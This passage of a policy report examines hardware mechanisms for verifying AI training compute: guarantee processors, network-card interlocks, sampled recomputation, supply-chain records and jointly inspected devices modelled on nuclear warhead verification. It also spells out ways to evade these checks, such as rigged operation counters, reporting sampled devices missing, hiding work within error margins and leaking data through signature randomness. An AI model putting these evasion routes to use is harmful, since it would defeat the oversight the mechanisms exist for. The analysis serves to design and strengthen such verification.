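To prevent this, inspectors need to identify the same physical object at the factory, in the rack and in the laboratory:

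1. Before delivery, observers record each device's public key and some feature of its enclosure that is hard to copy, such as the fine texture of its surface.
2. In the data centre, inspectors compare the enclosure with the record and ask the device to sign a fresh random number.
3. People from both sides seal the device in a container and travel with it.
4. At the laboratory, they check the seals, the enclosure and the signature again before anyone opens the device.

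An inspector needs to check both the device's signature and its enclosure, because a substitute with a stolen copy of the key could produce the signature, and an owner might put different electronics inside the original enclosure. An enclosure PUF links the signature to the enclosure, as long as the key never leaves the device.

An owner with only one uncompromised device can mislead inspectors by moving it from rack to rack ahead of them. Inspectors can prevent this by putting their own seal on every device they check, or by visiting several racks at the same time.

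An owner can also report a sampled device as lost, broken or already scrapped. Suppose an owner has altered 1% of its devices and reports each one missing when inspectors select it. A sample of 299 will contain about three altered devices, so the inspectors will see about 296 sound devices and record about three as missing. If they leave the missing devices out of their results, the owner passes every time.

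How suspicious three gaps are depends on how often honest owners lose devices. If one device in a thousand goes missing, three or more gaps in a sample of 299 would occur by chance only about once in 280 samples. If 2% go missing, about six gaps are normal and three would not be suspicious. An agreement therefore needs strict records of failures from the beginning, and owners should report each failure when it happens. The "all OK" messages help check these records, because a device can't have been scrapped before it sent its last message.

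Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can define refusal as a violation. The parties could apply the same rule to missing devices, counting each one as bad unless the owner produces its remains. Owners would then have to store broken accelerators instead of scrapping them, and inspectors would have to include the stored devices in the random sample.

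## Whether the processor sees what the accelerators really do

Suppose inspectors have checked a guarantee processor's design, silicon, firmware, keys and enclosure, and everything is sound. The accelerator beside it is still a closed commercial product, possibly one designed in the owner's country. If the accelerator's counter records only every second operation, a training run of 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations produces readings that add up to 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The guarantee processor then adds the readings correctly and puts a valid signature on a false statement that the run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

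The auditor has to find out where each reading comes from, and whether the owner or the accelerator's designer could have falsified it before it reached the guarantee processor. More checks on the processor itself can't settle this.

### Five sources of data

Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of data that a guarantee processor could use. Each depends on something outside the guarantee processor.

| Source | What it can show | What the reading depends on |
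|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's structure and current state | Every component that relays the data leaves them unchanged |
| Instructions | Which programs the accelerator received | The accelerator runs those programs and no others |
| Network traffic | How the accelerators work together | No data travel by another route |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations, memory use, network use | The accelerator counts correctly |
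| Power use | How hard the accelerator is working, and roughly at what | Nobody has altered the wiring or the sensor |

Performance counters are the most direct measure of how many operations an accelerator performs, but their accuracy depends entirely on the accelerator. Power readings depend on it much less, because falsifying them generally takes physical changes that an enclosure could reveal. But they are an imprecise measure, because the same number of operations can use different amounts of energy depending on the number format and how far the data move.

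Using several sources of evidence makes cheating harder only if one trick can't falsify them all. A rigged accelerator could supply false counts, false memory contents and a false record of its instructions that all agree. It has less control over a power sensor on its supply cable or a separate device on its network connection. The auditor should therefore compare at least one reading from inside the accelerator with one from outside.

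In the opening example, the accelerator counts half of its operations but uses power for all of them. An auditor could first run a test job with a known number of operations. If the counter is always wrong, the test exposes it. If it is wrong only during real training, the power used per counted operation roughly doubles when training starts. The owner might blame inefficient code, but would have to explain the inefficiency.

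Petrie and Aarne add that the device could keep its logs and reanalyse them later with better software. An owner who fools today's analysis could still be caught by a future version, which should deter a covert adversary more than an overt one.

### The interlock

An interlock relies less on the accelerator because the guarantee processor sits on the data path and directly monitors the data entering and leaving the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne say the processor can therefore treat the accelerator as a black box, with less need to understand or trust what happens inside. The same design could also work with accelerators from several companies, and their designers would have to disclose less.

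Even if the guarantee processor can't observe what happens inside the accelerators, it can calculate an upper limit on their operations by multiplying the time they were switched on by their maximum speed. For example, 16,000 accelerators with a maximum of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each could perform at most 1.24 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. This limit is hard to cheat if the auditor has the right maximum speed, but it is unfair to honest developers. If the accelerators averaged 40% of their maximum speed, they performed about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, yet the developer couldn't prove that the total stayed below 10<sup>26</sup>. A tighter limit requires evidence about what happened inside the accelerators.

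Traffic between accelerators supplies some of that evidence. A single accelerator in a large training run may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication whatever the run is for, so the auditor learns more from how results move through the cluster.

The guarantee processors can control those movements by encrypting everything they send. The operator first declares which devices may communicate. Each guarantee processor then creates a temporary key for its outgoing data and sends the key, encrypted, only to the approved recipients. If the owner secretly connects another cluster, it can't read the data it receives. In a stricter version, the guarantee processors must get permission from an outside authority before they exchange keys, so the authority learns about every cluster before the cluster starts work.

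The closer an interlock is to the accelerator's computing circuits, the more it sees and the faster it has to be. Petrie and Aarne give these rough figures for an Nvidia H100, assuming that encryption takes about 75 basic operations per byte:

| Position of the interlock | Data per second | Cost of encryption, as a share of the H100's computing power | What it can't see directly |
|---|---|---|---|
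| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% | Work that stays on the chip |
| On the fast links between neighbouring accelerators | 900 GB | 3% | Also, traffic between a chip and its memory |
| On the connection to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% | Also, traffic between neighbouring accelerators |

A slower interlock could authenticate only a random selection of data blocks. The sender attaches an apparent signature to every block, but only some are real, and an attacker can't tell which. This saves a lot of computing, but the data are no longer secret and small changes may go undetected. If the devices check one block in 100, an attacker who alters ten blocks has about a 90% chance of escaping notice.

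### Using the network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an outside group to build an interlock. The card connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre, and operators can replace it without changing the accelerator. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers, and it fits them to Nvidia's NVL72 racks in place of the standard ones. But large cloud companies have their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, and replacing those would be expensive.

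The card also misses much of the traffic. In an NVL72, 72 accelerators exchange data through fast internal switches, and this data never reaches the network cards, so the black box is the whole rack. A separate network handles internet connections and stored copies of models, and a third carries management data. If the guarantee processors monitored only the cards that link racks for training, a finished model could leave by another route without an operation count.

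A network-card interlock would still make a very large hidden training run difficult. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, 72 accelerators could perform 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 90 days, less than 1% of 10<sup>26</sup>. Even if they were ten times as fast, a developer would need many racks working together, and the network cards would carry the traffic between them. The interlock is much weaker against work that divides into independent jobs, such as running thousands of copies of a finished model.

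### What can stay hidden

The interlock paper acknowledges two gaps. The first is that memory readings may be false. A network card can request the contents of an accelerator's memory, but the request and the reply may pass through several other components, and a sophisticated attacker might replace the reply. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked such requests from other companies' devices, so Nvidia might have to change it first.

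Petrie and Aarne leave open how easily an attacker could invent a complete, believable workload if the memory readings were false but the network readings were true. They would like checks that make forgery harder with every operation, so that one piece of false data is not enough. Putting the guarantee processor in the memory package itself would shorten the path from the memory to the processor. Memory makers are trying to add processors there for other reasons, but as of April 2025 memory had little or no built-in processing capability.

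The other gap is that the operation log can miss work that never crosses the interlock, such as practice solutions that an accelerator generates and then discards. The upper limit based on running time would include this work, but it overcounts, as already described.

### Recomputing a random sample

The guarantee processor can also check an accelerator's results by repeating some of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare each operation as the accelerator performs it, for example "multiply these two matrices and store the result here". The guarantee processor then recomputes a random part of the result on its own circuits, so a flaw in the accelerator doesn't affect the recomputed values.

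Petrie and Aarne's target is for the guarantee processor to match one of a Blackwell chip's 192 computing blocks. Such a processor could repeat at most about 0.5% of the chip's work, but this can be enough to check the work by sampling. If the accelerator multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the result has a million entries, and the guarantee processor can recompute any of them from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. It could check about 5,200 entries in the time the accelerator takes to produce the full result.

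| False entries | Chance that the check finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 574 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% |

An accelerator would also face a 95% chance of detection if it spread the false entries across 574 multiplications, falsifying one in each. Training involves so many multiplications that regular falsification would soon be detected.

Moving the data may limit these checks more than the arithmetic does. Recomputing one entry takes 1,000 multiplications, but the guarantee processor has to read 2,000 input numbers to do it. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the check has to allow small discrepancies, and an attacker could try to hide changes within that allowance.

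The accelerator must also commit to its full result before it receives the list of entries the guarantee processor will check. Otherwise it could calculate only those entries and spend the rest of its time on other work. It could commit by sending a hash of the result, though this would reduce speed somewhat. If the guarantee processor reads the inputs and results from memory, it also needs some assurance that those readings are accurate.

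Correct results show that the accelerator did the declared work, but not that it did nothing else. An accelerator might finish its declared job in six hours, spend four more on a forbidden one, and report that the declared job took all ten. Baker and colleagues suggest three signs of this: the declared job runs more slowly than it should, the accelerator uses more power than the job needs, or its detailed physical measurements don't match the job.

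These comparisons need a good estimate of how fast an efficient developer could run the job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. The same percentage error can also hide more work in a larger fleet. With 100,000 accelerators, a 10% margin of error could hide the work of 10,000. To notice hidden work on 5,000 accelerators, the auditor would need a margin below 5% in that fleet and below 0.125% in a fleet of 4 million.

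A larger set of trusted computers could repeat whole segments of a training run instead of single entries. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early version of this idea, in which the accelerator's firmware occasionally saves a copy of the model from memory. The developer keeps the training data, settings and intermediate versions, and inspectors check that repeating the training produces the saved copy. This works only if the accelerator's own firmware saves the right data. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might be able to forge results it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests.

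If the trusted computers use the same chips as the owner's accelerators, they might also share a backdoor with them. To avoid this, the owner could convert its code to run on different hardware. Simulating the original chips on other hardware would make the conversion unnecessary, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs around 10,000 times as much, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

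### Separate hardware or built-in security

The alternative to a separate device is to have the accelerator's own security features report on its work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the clearest view, because the accelerator has direct access to its programs and data. A separate device has to infer what happened from outside. But with built-in verification, the same chip does the work and checks it, and Baker and colleagues describe six problems with this. A separate guarantee processor solves some of them better than others.

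| Problem with built-in security | Effect of using a separate device |
|---|---|
| Hardware security has a mixed record | Little by itself, since researchers have also broken dedicated security chips |
| Accelerator makers neglect good security practice | The designers can make security and outside testing a priority from the start |
| Speed and security compete | The conflict is smaller, but returns if the device has to handle fast network traffic |
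| The auditor may not trust the suppliers | The parties can choose different suppliers for the device |
| The owner controls the surroundings | None, so the device still needs an enclosure and inspections |
| Nobody can repair flaws in finished hardware | The owner can replace the device and keep the accelerator |

The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended reserving a region of the chip for security alone, but Nvidia's GPUs use a processor with broader duties. The server processors that manage accelerators can also have security flaws. The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk* mentions one in AMD's server processors, since patched, that could let a dishonest cloud provider forge attestations.

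These comparisons favour separate hardware when the auditor distrusts the accelerator's designer. The advantage is smaller if the guarantee processor is a block on the accelerator's die, because it then shares the accelerator's foundry and release schedule and cannot be replaced separately.

For a separate device to capture all the traffic between accelerators, engineers would have to redesign communication hardware that is often proprietary or in the same package as the accelerator. A device farther away is easier to install but captures less. It also can't read encrypted traffic without the keys, whereas an interlock that does the encryption already has them. Precise monitoring might require one device for every accelerator, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.

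Baker and colleagues propose using built-in security, network monitoring and physical sensors together, because an owner who defeats one may not be able to defeat the others. This works best if the three are independent. If the network monitor gets its readings from the accelerator's firmware, a single flaw could defeat both the monitor and the built-in security.

### Accelerators with no guarantee processor

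These methods give no information about accelerators that have no guarantee processor, and a forbidden training run would not need a large share of the world's accelerators. If 1% of 2 million accelerators were missing from the records, those 20,000 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 145 days, with each running at 40% of a maximum speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

Older accelerators are especially hard to cover. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might not be able to upgrade or even find many of them. An auditor therefore can't reliably rule out training runs small enough to be done on these chips. As accelerators improve, the old chips matter less for the most advanced models, but an owner can still use them for smaller ones.

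Supply-chain records offer the strongest evidence about new accelerators. Observers could count them at the factory and record each sale and transfer. Inspectors would then check the location and owner of randomly sampled chips, from manufacture until destruction. The number of accelerators that leave the factory should equal the number in declared data centres, in storage and in transit, plus the number recorded as destroyed. Small buyers could be exempt, but the exemption would need limits so that one buyer couldn't collect thousands of accelerators through many small companies.

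A count that starts at known factories misses accelerators made in a secret factory. It also can't show that a guarantee processor is still connected to the accelerator it left the factory with. This matters most for devices added after manufacture. The records should therefore link each guarantee processor to a particular accelerator, and inspectors should check that the two are still connected.

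A lock that stops accelerators from working without a valid licence would make them much less useful in a hidden data centre. But someone would first have to find the factories and make sure every new accelerator included the lock. It would not affect older accelerators, and it would give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down compliant owners too.

Other evidence has to cover what the records miss. Satellite pictures might show a data centre's construction or waste heat, and suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment might report unexplained orders. Inspectors could visit data centres during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at other facilities. But an owner could build underground or underwater, or divide training among many small sites. Supply-chain records would still work against small sites, because their accelerators would have to come from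 somewhere.

People may also reveal a hidden project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists aren't directly comparable and probably leave out many people, such as construction workers. A secret project could use a smaller, carefully chosen group, and AI systems that write code and do research may reduce the number further. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work are valuable, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

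An owner can also combine small violations. It might hide 3,000 accelerators' worth of work within the margin of error in its declared data centres and use 3,000 undeclared accelerators elsewhere. Each amount might be below the auditor's limit for its category while the total exceeds the overall limit. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit for each category, such as half the overall limit.

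### The risk to the owner

The more of an accelerator's work a guarantee processor can observe, the more an attacker who took control of the processor could harm the owner. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that in October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated on an Nvidia platform that an attacker who controls a component with access to a server's memory could change an AI model's answers.

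Designers could let the guarantee processor read memory but not change it. This would protect the model from sabotage through that connection, but a compromised processor could still try to leak what it reads. An interlock is harder to restrict because it has to forward the accelerator's traffic and may also have to encrypt or block it.

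## Inspection that both the owner and the auditor accept

The owner worries that the guarantee processor might spy on it or sabotage its accelerators, while the auditor worries that the processor might sign false statements to help the owner. Both therefore want to inspect the device, but each has reason to suspect that the other will tamper with it during an inspection.

If the parties have not agreed on how to inspect a chip, a dispute about it is one side's word against the other's. In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 accelerator, and Nvidia denied there were any. The buyer's side had no agreed way to check this denial, which a dishonest manufacturer would also have made.

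### What each side has to check

Security specialists commonly distinguish three properties of a computer system. Confidentiality means nobody else can read the owner's data, integrity means nobody can alter it, and availability means nobody can erase it or stop the owner from running a computation. Dalrymple's proposal guarantees the owner confidentiality and integrity but lets the governing body (the regulator or group of states that sets the rules) control availability under disclosed policies.

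To check confidentiality, the owner has to look for every route by which data could leave. Dalrymple makes this easier by requiring the device to work without an outgoing connection. New rules could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Even a location check could work this way, with the device calculating its position from signed satellite broadcasts. Dalrymple would also surround the device with sources of ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to mask any signals that leak through the enclosure. The owner can then focus on inspecting the diode and the noise sources, which is easier than proving that the processor never emits signals that carry confidential data.

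A device that reports to an auditor still needs a way to get its statements to the auditor. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner physically limit the device's messages to agreed amounts and contents. If the owner's staff carry each statement out themselves, they can read it first.

To check integrity, the owner could run the same job with and without the guarantee processor and compare the results. This would reveal a device that corrupts data all the time, but not one that waits for a trigger. Read-only access to the accelerator's memory gives better protection, but the owner has to confirm that the access is read-only.

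Availability requires checks by both sides. The governing body needs to know that the device will block forbidden work and that breaking into the enclosure leaves the owner with a useless chip. It can test both by submitting forbidden jobs to sample devices and drilling through their enclosures. The owner needs to know that the governing body has no undisclosed off switch. Testing can't rule out a switch with a secret trigger, so the owner has to study the circuit and the firmware.

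Dalrymple also allows policies to contain some confidential material, such as material for evaluating AI models. An owner who can't read the questions in a safety test can't tell whether somebody wrote them to make one company's models fail. The confidential part could then work as an off switch even though the governing body had disclosed that the policy existed.

The auditor wants the device in a sealed enclosure that nobody can open unnoticed, but the owner is reluctant to install a rival's sealed device without looking inside. One solution is for each side to open other copies of the same device.

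### Authentication and certification

Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem for decades. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its warheads, inspectors want to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead. Measuring its radiation in detail could show this, but would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, which are measuring systems that process the secret readings internally and display only a result such as "pass" or "fail".

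The inspectors and the host (the state that owns the warheads) both have to trust this equipment. Authentication gives the inspectors confidence that the results are true and that the host can't manipulate them with a hidden switch. Certification gives the host confidence that the equipment won't leak secrets, on purpose or through a malfunction. For a guarantee processor, the auditor would authenticate the hardware and the owner would certify it.

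*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after about thirty years of research, no project had produced measurement equipment that satisfied both the host and the inspectors. One difficulty is that the inspectors may want to take the equipment away and examine it after a measurement, but the host doesn't want to release a machine that has just held secret readings.

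Most earlier designers wanted simple equipment but built complicated machines. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. A prototype that Kütt and Glaser built in 2015 ran Linux on an 866-megahertz processor. Much of its software was open source, but the processor and circuit board were proprietary.

The choice of measurement affects what the equipment has to keep secret. Some systems check attributes, such as whether an object contains at least a certain amount of plutonium. Others compare the object's measurements with a template, a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Template systems can use simpler detectors and finish in minutes instead of hours, but the template is secret, and someone has to store it safely between inspections.

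### The British and Norwegian project

The United Kingdom and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015), a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had never before collaborated on this kind of research. Britain could not legally share weapon secrets with Norway, so the team began with cobalt-60, a radioactive material unrelated to warhead design. The UK government says this let the participants discuss every technical problem freely. They first took two jointly designed prototypes into the field in June 2009, during an exercise in Norway (UK government, 2010).

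A later version checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, without displaying the ratio. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples.

The team also wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Ada is a high-level programming language that is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler. Assembly code is harder to read but corresponds closely to the instructions the processor runs. The designers of a guarantee processor face the same choice, because readable source code is of limited use to an auditor who can't trust the compiler.

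Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the device is only a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection. The researchers knew what was in each laboratory sample, but inspectors wouldn't, and they would have to decide what a "fail" meant.

Britain and Norway also rehearsed inspections between two fictional states. In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where British staff played the hosts and were told to put security first. The hosts refused to share building plans and described the building's purpose ambiguously. They also wouldn't explain how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether a seal on one would work. Fire and explosives rules cut the inspectors' time inside. They left without a full understanding of the building or a suitable plan for inspecting it.

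The two countries were friendly and both wanted the exercise to succeed, so rivals would probably find it harder. The two governments concluded that the parties should settle detailed procedures before a visit, because a host that has to improvise will be extremely cautious. They also found that existing safety and security procedures may have to change, which can take a long time because national regulators must consent. An AI company would face similar problems if inspectors waited until they arrived at a data centre to ask to open a rack.

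### A measuring device built on a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid complicated electronics by using very old ones. They based their device on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose MOS 6502 processor dates from the 1970s.

They give two main reasons for this choice. The processor has only 4,237 transistors and so little computing power that a hidden program would be extremely difficult to fit. It also dates from the 1970s, before anyone had designed the equipment for this warhead inspection, so it is implausible that someone built in a flaw to cheat it. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors, so people may understand it better than any other processor.

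The device measures gamma rays, a form of radiation whose energies depend on the material that emits them. An inspection goes as follows:

1. A detector turns each gamma ray into a voltage pulse, whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. A custom circuit card measures the pulse and passes the result to the Apple IIe.
3. The computer records 262,144 pulses, which takes two to three minutes at 2,000 a second, and sorts them by energy into 256 channels.
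4. It finds a known peak from thorium welding rods wrapped around the detector and uses it to calibrate the scale.
5. It combines the channels into twelve wide bins and compares them with the template.

The program calculates (M − T)<sup>2</sup> / T for each of the twelve bins, where M is the measured count and T is the template count, and adds up the results. If a bin has 10,000 counts in the template and 10,100 in the measurement, it adds 1 to the total, which is about what chance alone would produce. A measured count of 10,500 adds 25, so four bins like that would bring the total to 100. Kütt and Glaser used 100 as the threshold for a fail, but in practice the parties would have to negotiate the threshold.

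The test object was a pair of cobalt-60 sources, and the "invalid" object was the same pair with a weak caesium-137 source added. Kütt and Glaser measured each object 150 times, and the program's scores clearly separated the two. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, which makes a complete review realistic.

This shows that a 1970s processor is powerful enough for the job, but not that the device could catch a determined cheat, because nobody tried to imitate the template and the test involved no warheads. The argument from age is also incomplete, because factories still make the 6502 and a host could supply a new, altered chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser therefore propose using X-ray microscopy to compare chips with the known circuit, or finding a way to confirm the chips' age. The inspector would also have to check the custom cards, which are not vintage, although their schematics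 are public.

### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

Anyone who works on a guarantee processor today knows its purpose, and so would a saboteur. The processor therefore can't benefit from its designers not knowing how people will use it.

Old chips are also far too slow for most of the work. A 6502 running at 1 megahertz can move at most about a million bytes a second. An interlock on an 800-gigabit network card would have to move and encrypt 100 billion bytes a second, or 100,000 times as many.

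An information barrier also has an easier job than a guarantee processor. It takes one measurement in a few minutes, and both sides can then lock the device away. A guarantee processor has to work for years in the owner's building, and there may be millions of them. Warheads of the same type give similar readings, so they can be checked against a template, but every training run is different. A faulty guarantee processor with the power to enforce rules could also shut down a data centre that cost billions of dollars, while a faulty information barrier can only give a wrong answer about a warhead.

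Simple hardware might still suit one small part of the device. If each side supplies its own guarantee processor, the device needs a circuit to compare their results. A few thousand large transistors could be enough for short statements, and both sides could examine every one.

### A two-way inspection, step by step

The idea of examining some copies and installing others could work as follows for 10,000 guarantee processors. The numbers are illustrative.

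1. Experts from both sides agree on the design and record a hash of every file.
2. A factory makes 10,700 devices while observers from both sides watch.
3. A random draw that neither side controls assigns 300 devices to the auditor's laboratory, 300 to the owner's laboratory and 100 to a sealed reserve.
4. The other 10,000 wait in a store that neither side can enter alone.
5. Each laboratory examines its devices in any way it likes and never returns them.
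6. If neither laboratory finds a problem, both sides escort the 10,000 devices to the data centre and watch the owner's staff install them. The inspectors then add their seals.

**Joint design.** Aarne and Petrie suggest that the parties justify each design choice to one another, because a subtle weakness may look harmless in the finished design files. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A participant who insists on an unusual number or component would have to explain why it is better than the alternatives.

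Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the enclosure, since engineers have no equivalent of a mathematical proof for physical defences. If the parties can't work together, each bloc could build one enclosure, with one placed inside the other. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's accelerators, which would give it a strong motive to make them hard to break. They don't recommend this for the guarantee processor itself, because the bloc that made it could hide a flaw that restricts its rival's chips.

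The random draw takes place after manufacture, so nobody at the factory knows which devices will go to a laboratory. If 1% of the devices were altered, each laboratory would have about a 95% chance of receiving at least one. Aarne and Petrie would also assign devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur who alters one batch can't arrange for a particular buyer to receive it. They would give randomly chosen devices to independent security researchers, and pay teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the production process.

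The auditor and the owner would each have the device inspected in their own laboratory. The auditor's laboratory would look for ways to make the device give false reports. It would compare the chip with its layout, read the start-up code and try to extract the signing key. The owner's laboratory would look for radio transmissions, undocumented commands and circuits that could write to the accelerator's memory. Because the laboratories work separately, neither has to reveal its best methods to the other.

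But private examination makes false accusations possible. A laboratory that has a device to itself for a month could plant a backdoor in it and then blame the other side. The reserve helps settle such disputes because both sides can open its devices together. If the alleged flaw is in every chip, the first one they open should contain it. If it is in only 1% of chips, the reserve has about a 63% chance of containing a flawed one, so an honest accuser might fail to prove its case. Cameras that both sides control could record the first steps of each examination, but this would reveal some of the laboratory's methods.

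**Escorted installation.** Baker and colleagues write that the host's representatives accompany inspectors continuously during nuclear inspections. In a data centre, the escorts would stop inspectors from photographing equipment or attaching anything to it, while the inspectors would make sure nobody swapped the devices on the way from the store.

Destroying or giving up 700 devices adds 7% to the number the parties need. The samples don't have to grow with the order, so the percentage would be much smaller for an order of a million devices.

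Later inspections are harder because once a guarantee processor has worked beside an accelerator, its memory may contain the owner's secrets. The owner then has the same reason to keep the processor on site that the host of a warhead inspection has to keep the inspection equipment. The parties could erase the memory together, but the auditor might lose evidence and the owner might doubt that everything was gone.

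The owner and the auditor could instead examine the device in a laboratory inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for computers that check an owner's work. The auditor supplies and operates the equipment in an inner room, and the owner controls the room around it. The owner can block radio signals with a metal cage, search people for storage devices as they leave and limit what information goes out. The owner therefore doesn't have to trust the equipment completely, but still has to worry about an operator who memorises something or bribes a guard.

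### What each party could still do

The owner's best opportunity to tamper comes after installation, when the auditor's staff have left and the devices remain in the owner's building. The laboratories' clean results apply only to the day the store was unlocked. From then on, the auditor relies on the seals, the enclosure and repeat inspections. Aarne and Petrie also propose that each device log when it loses power, so that the owner would have to explain any long gap.

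The auditor's side has its best opportunity to sabotage the devices before manufacture. If its experts hid an off switch in the agreed design, all 10,700 devices would contain it, and the owner's laboratory could examine 300 of them without recognising it. A data diode blocks only outgoing messages, so it wouldn't stop an incoming shutdown command, which could arrive inside a genuine rule update.

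The owner could reduce this risk by installing each update on a few accelerators first and waiting a week. But Dalrymple wants rule updates to be possible as often as every ten minutes, so that the governing body can respond to an emergency. The owner can't properly inspect updates that fast. The parties could agree in advance on a few emergency rules that the owner has already examined, and allow only those to take effect at once.

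The auditor's side could use signatures to smuggle out the owner's data. A rigged device could replace the random number behind each signature with 32 bytes of that data, encrypted to look random, and an accomplice who knows the device's secret key could recover it. If 10,000 devices each signed one statement a day, they could leak 320 kilobytes daily, and copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 8,000 years. But a single signature could leak the encryption key to a stored copy of the model, since the key fits in 32 bytes. The owner might therefore insist that inspectors check signatures inside the data centre and take away only the results.

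### Who may approve the rules

An owner who has inspected the device thoroughly still has to worry about what rules it will enforce next year. Aarne and Petrie think this concern is much smaller if the device only verifies. The owner then knows what each statement reveals and can refuse to provide it, although other states may retaliate. The owner can't refuse a rule that the device enforces, so whether the device is acceptable also depends on who approves the rules.

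In the basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs must all sign each change. This protects each of them from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant member decide how strict the rules can be, because nothing passes without its consent. Smaller states could share one vote.

The alternative is to require a supermajority. If a rule needs 70 votes out of 100, a state needs 31 to block it alone. If it has fewer, the others could outvote it and, for example, slow down a type of accelerator that only that state uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto.

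Vetoes cause trouble when rules expire. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, every device locks. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the rules on its own chips could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the old rules. With three approvers, the options are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers who must refuse to cause a shutdown | Approvers who could secretly extend old rules |
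|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

A state that acts as an approver could use a secret extension to keep some of its own data centres on the old rules while publicly agreeing to stricter ones. Attestation would show which rules a device uses, but the state could claim that the devices still on the old rules had been lost in transit.

A device whose rules have expired could also fall back to a permanent baseline instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie suggest the baseline might allow any computation on a small enough cluster and the use of models the approvers had already declared safe. A dispute would then interrupt the development of advanced AI without stopping hospitals or businesses from using existing systems. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into early devices.

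The parties might also restrict their own future powers. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to rule out certain policies permanently, so that the governing body can make promises it can't break. Aarne and Petrie consider a simpler version in which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners would then have little to fear from later updates, but the governing body would have to begin with very strict rules and couldn't tighten them if a new danger appeared.

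Licences raise the same question about who can switch off a particular owner's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so an owner would lose the use of its chips only if all of them refused. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the auditor would learn of every licence but couldn't withhold one. A small, known group of the owner's chips would issue the licences, and the auditor would monitor all communication with that group. The owner would still have to protect the group from sabotage, perhaps by keeping spare licensing chips in secure places that the auditor can check.
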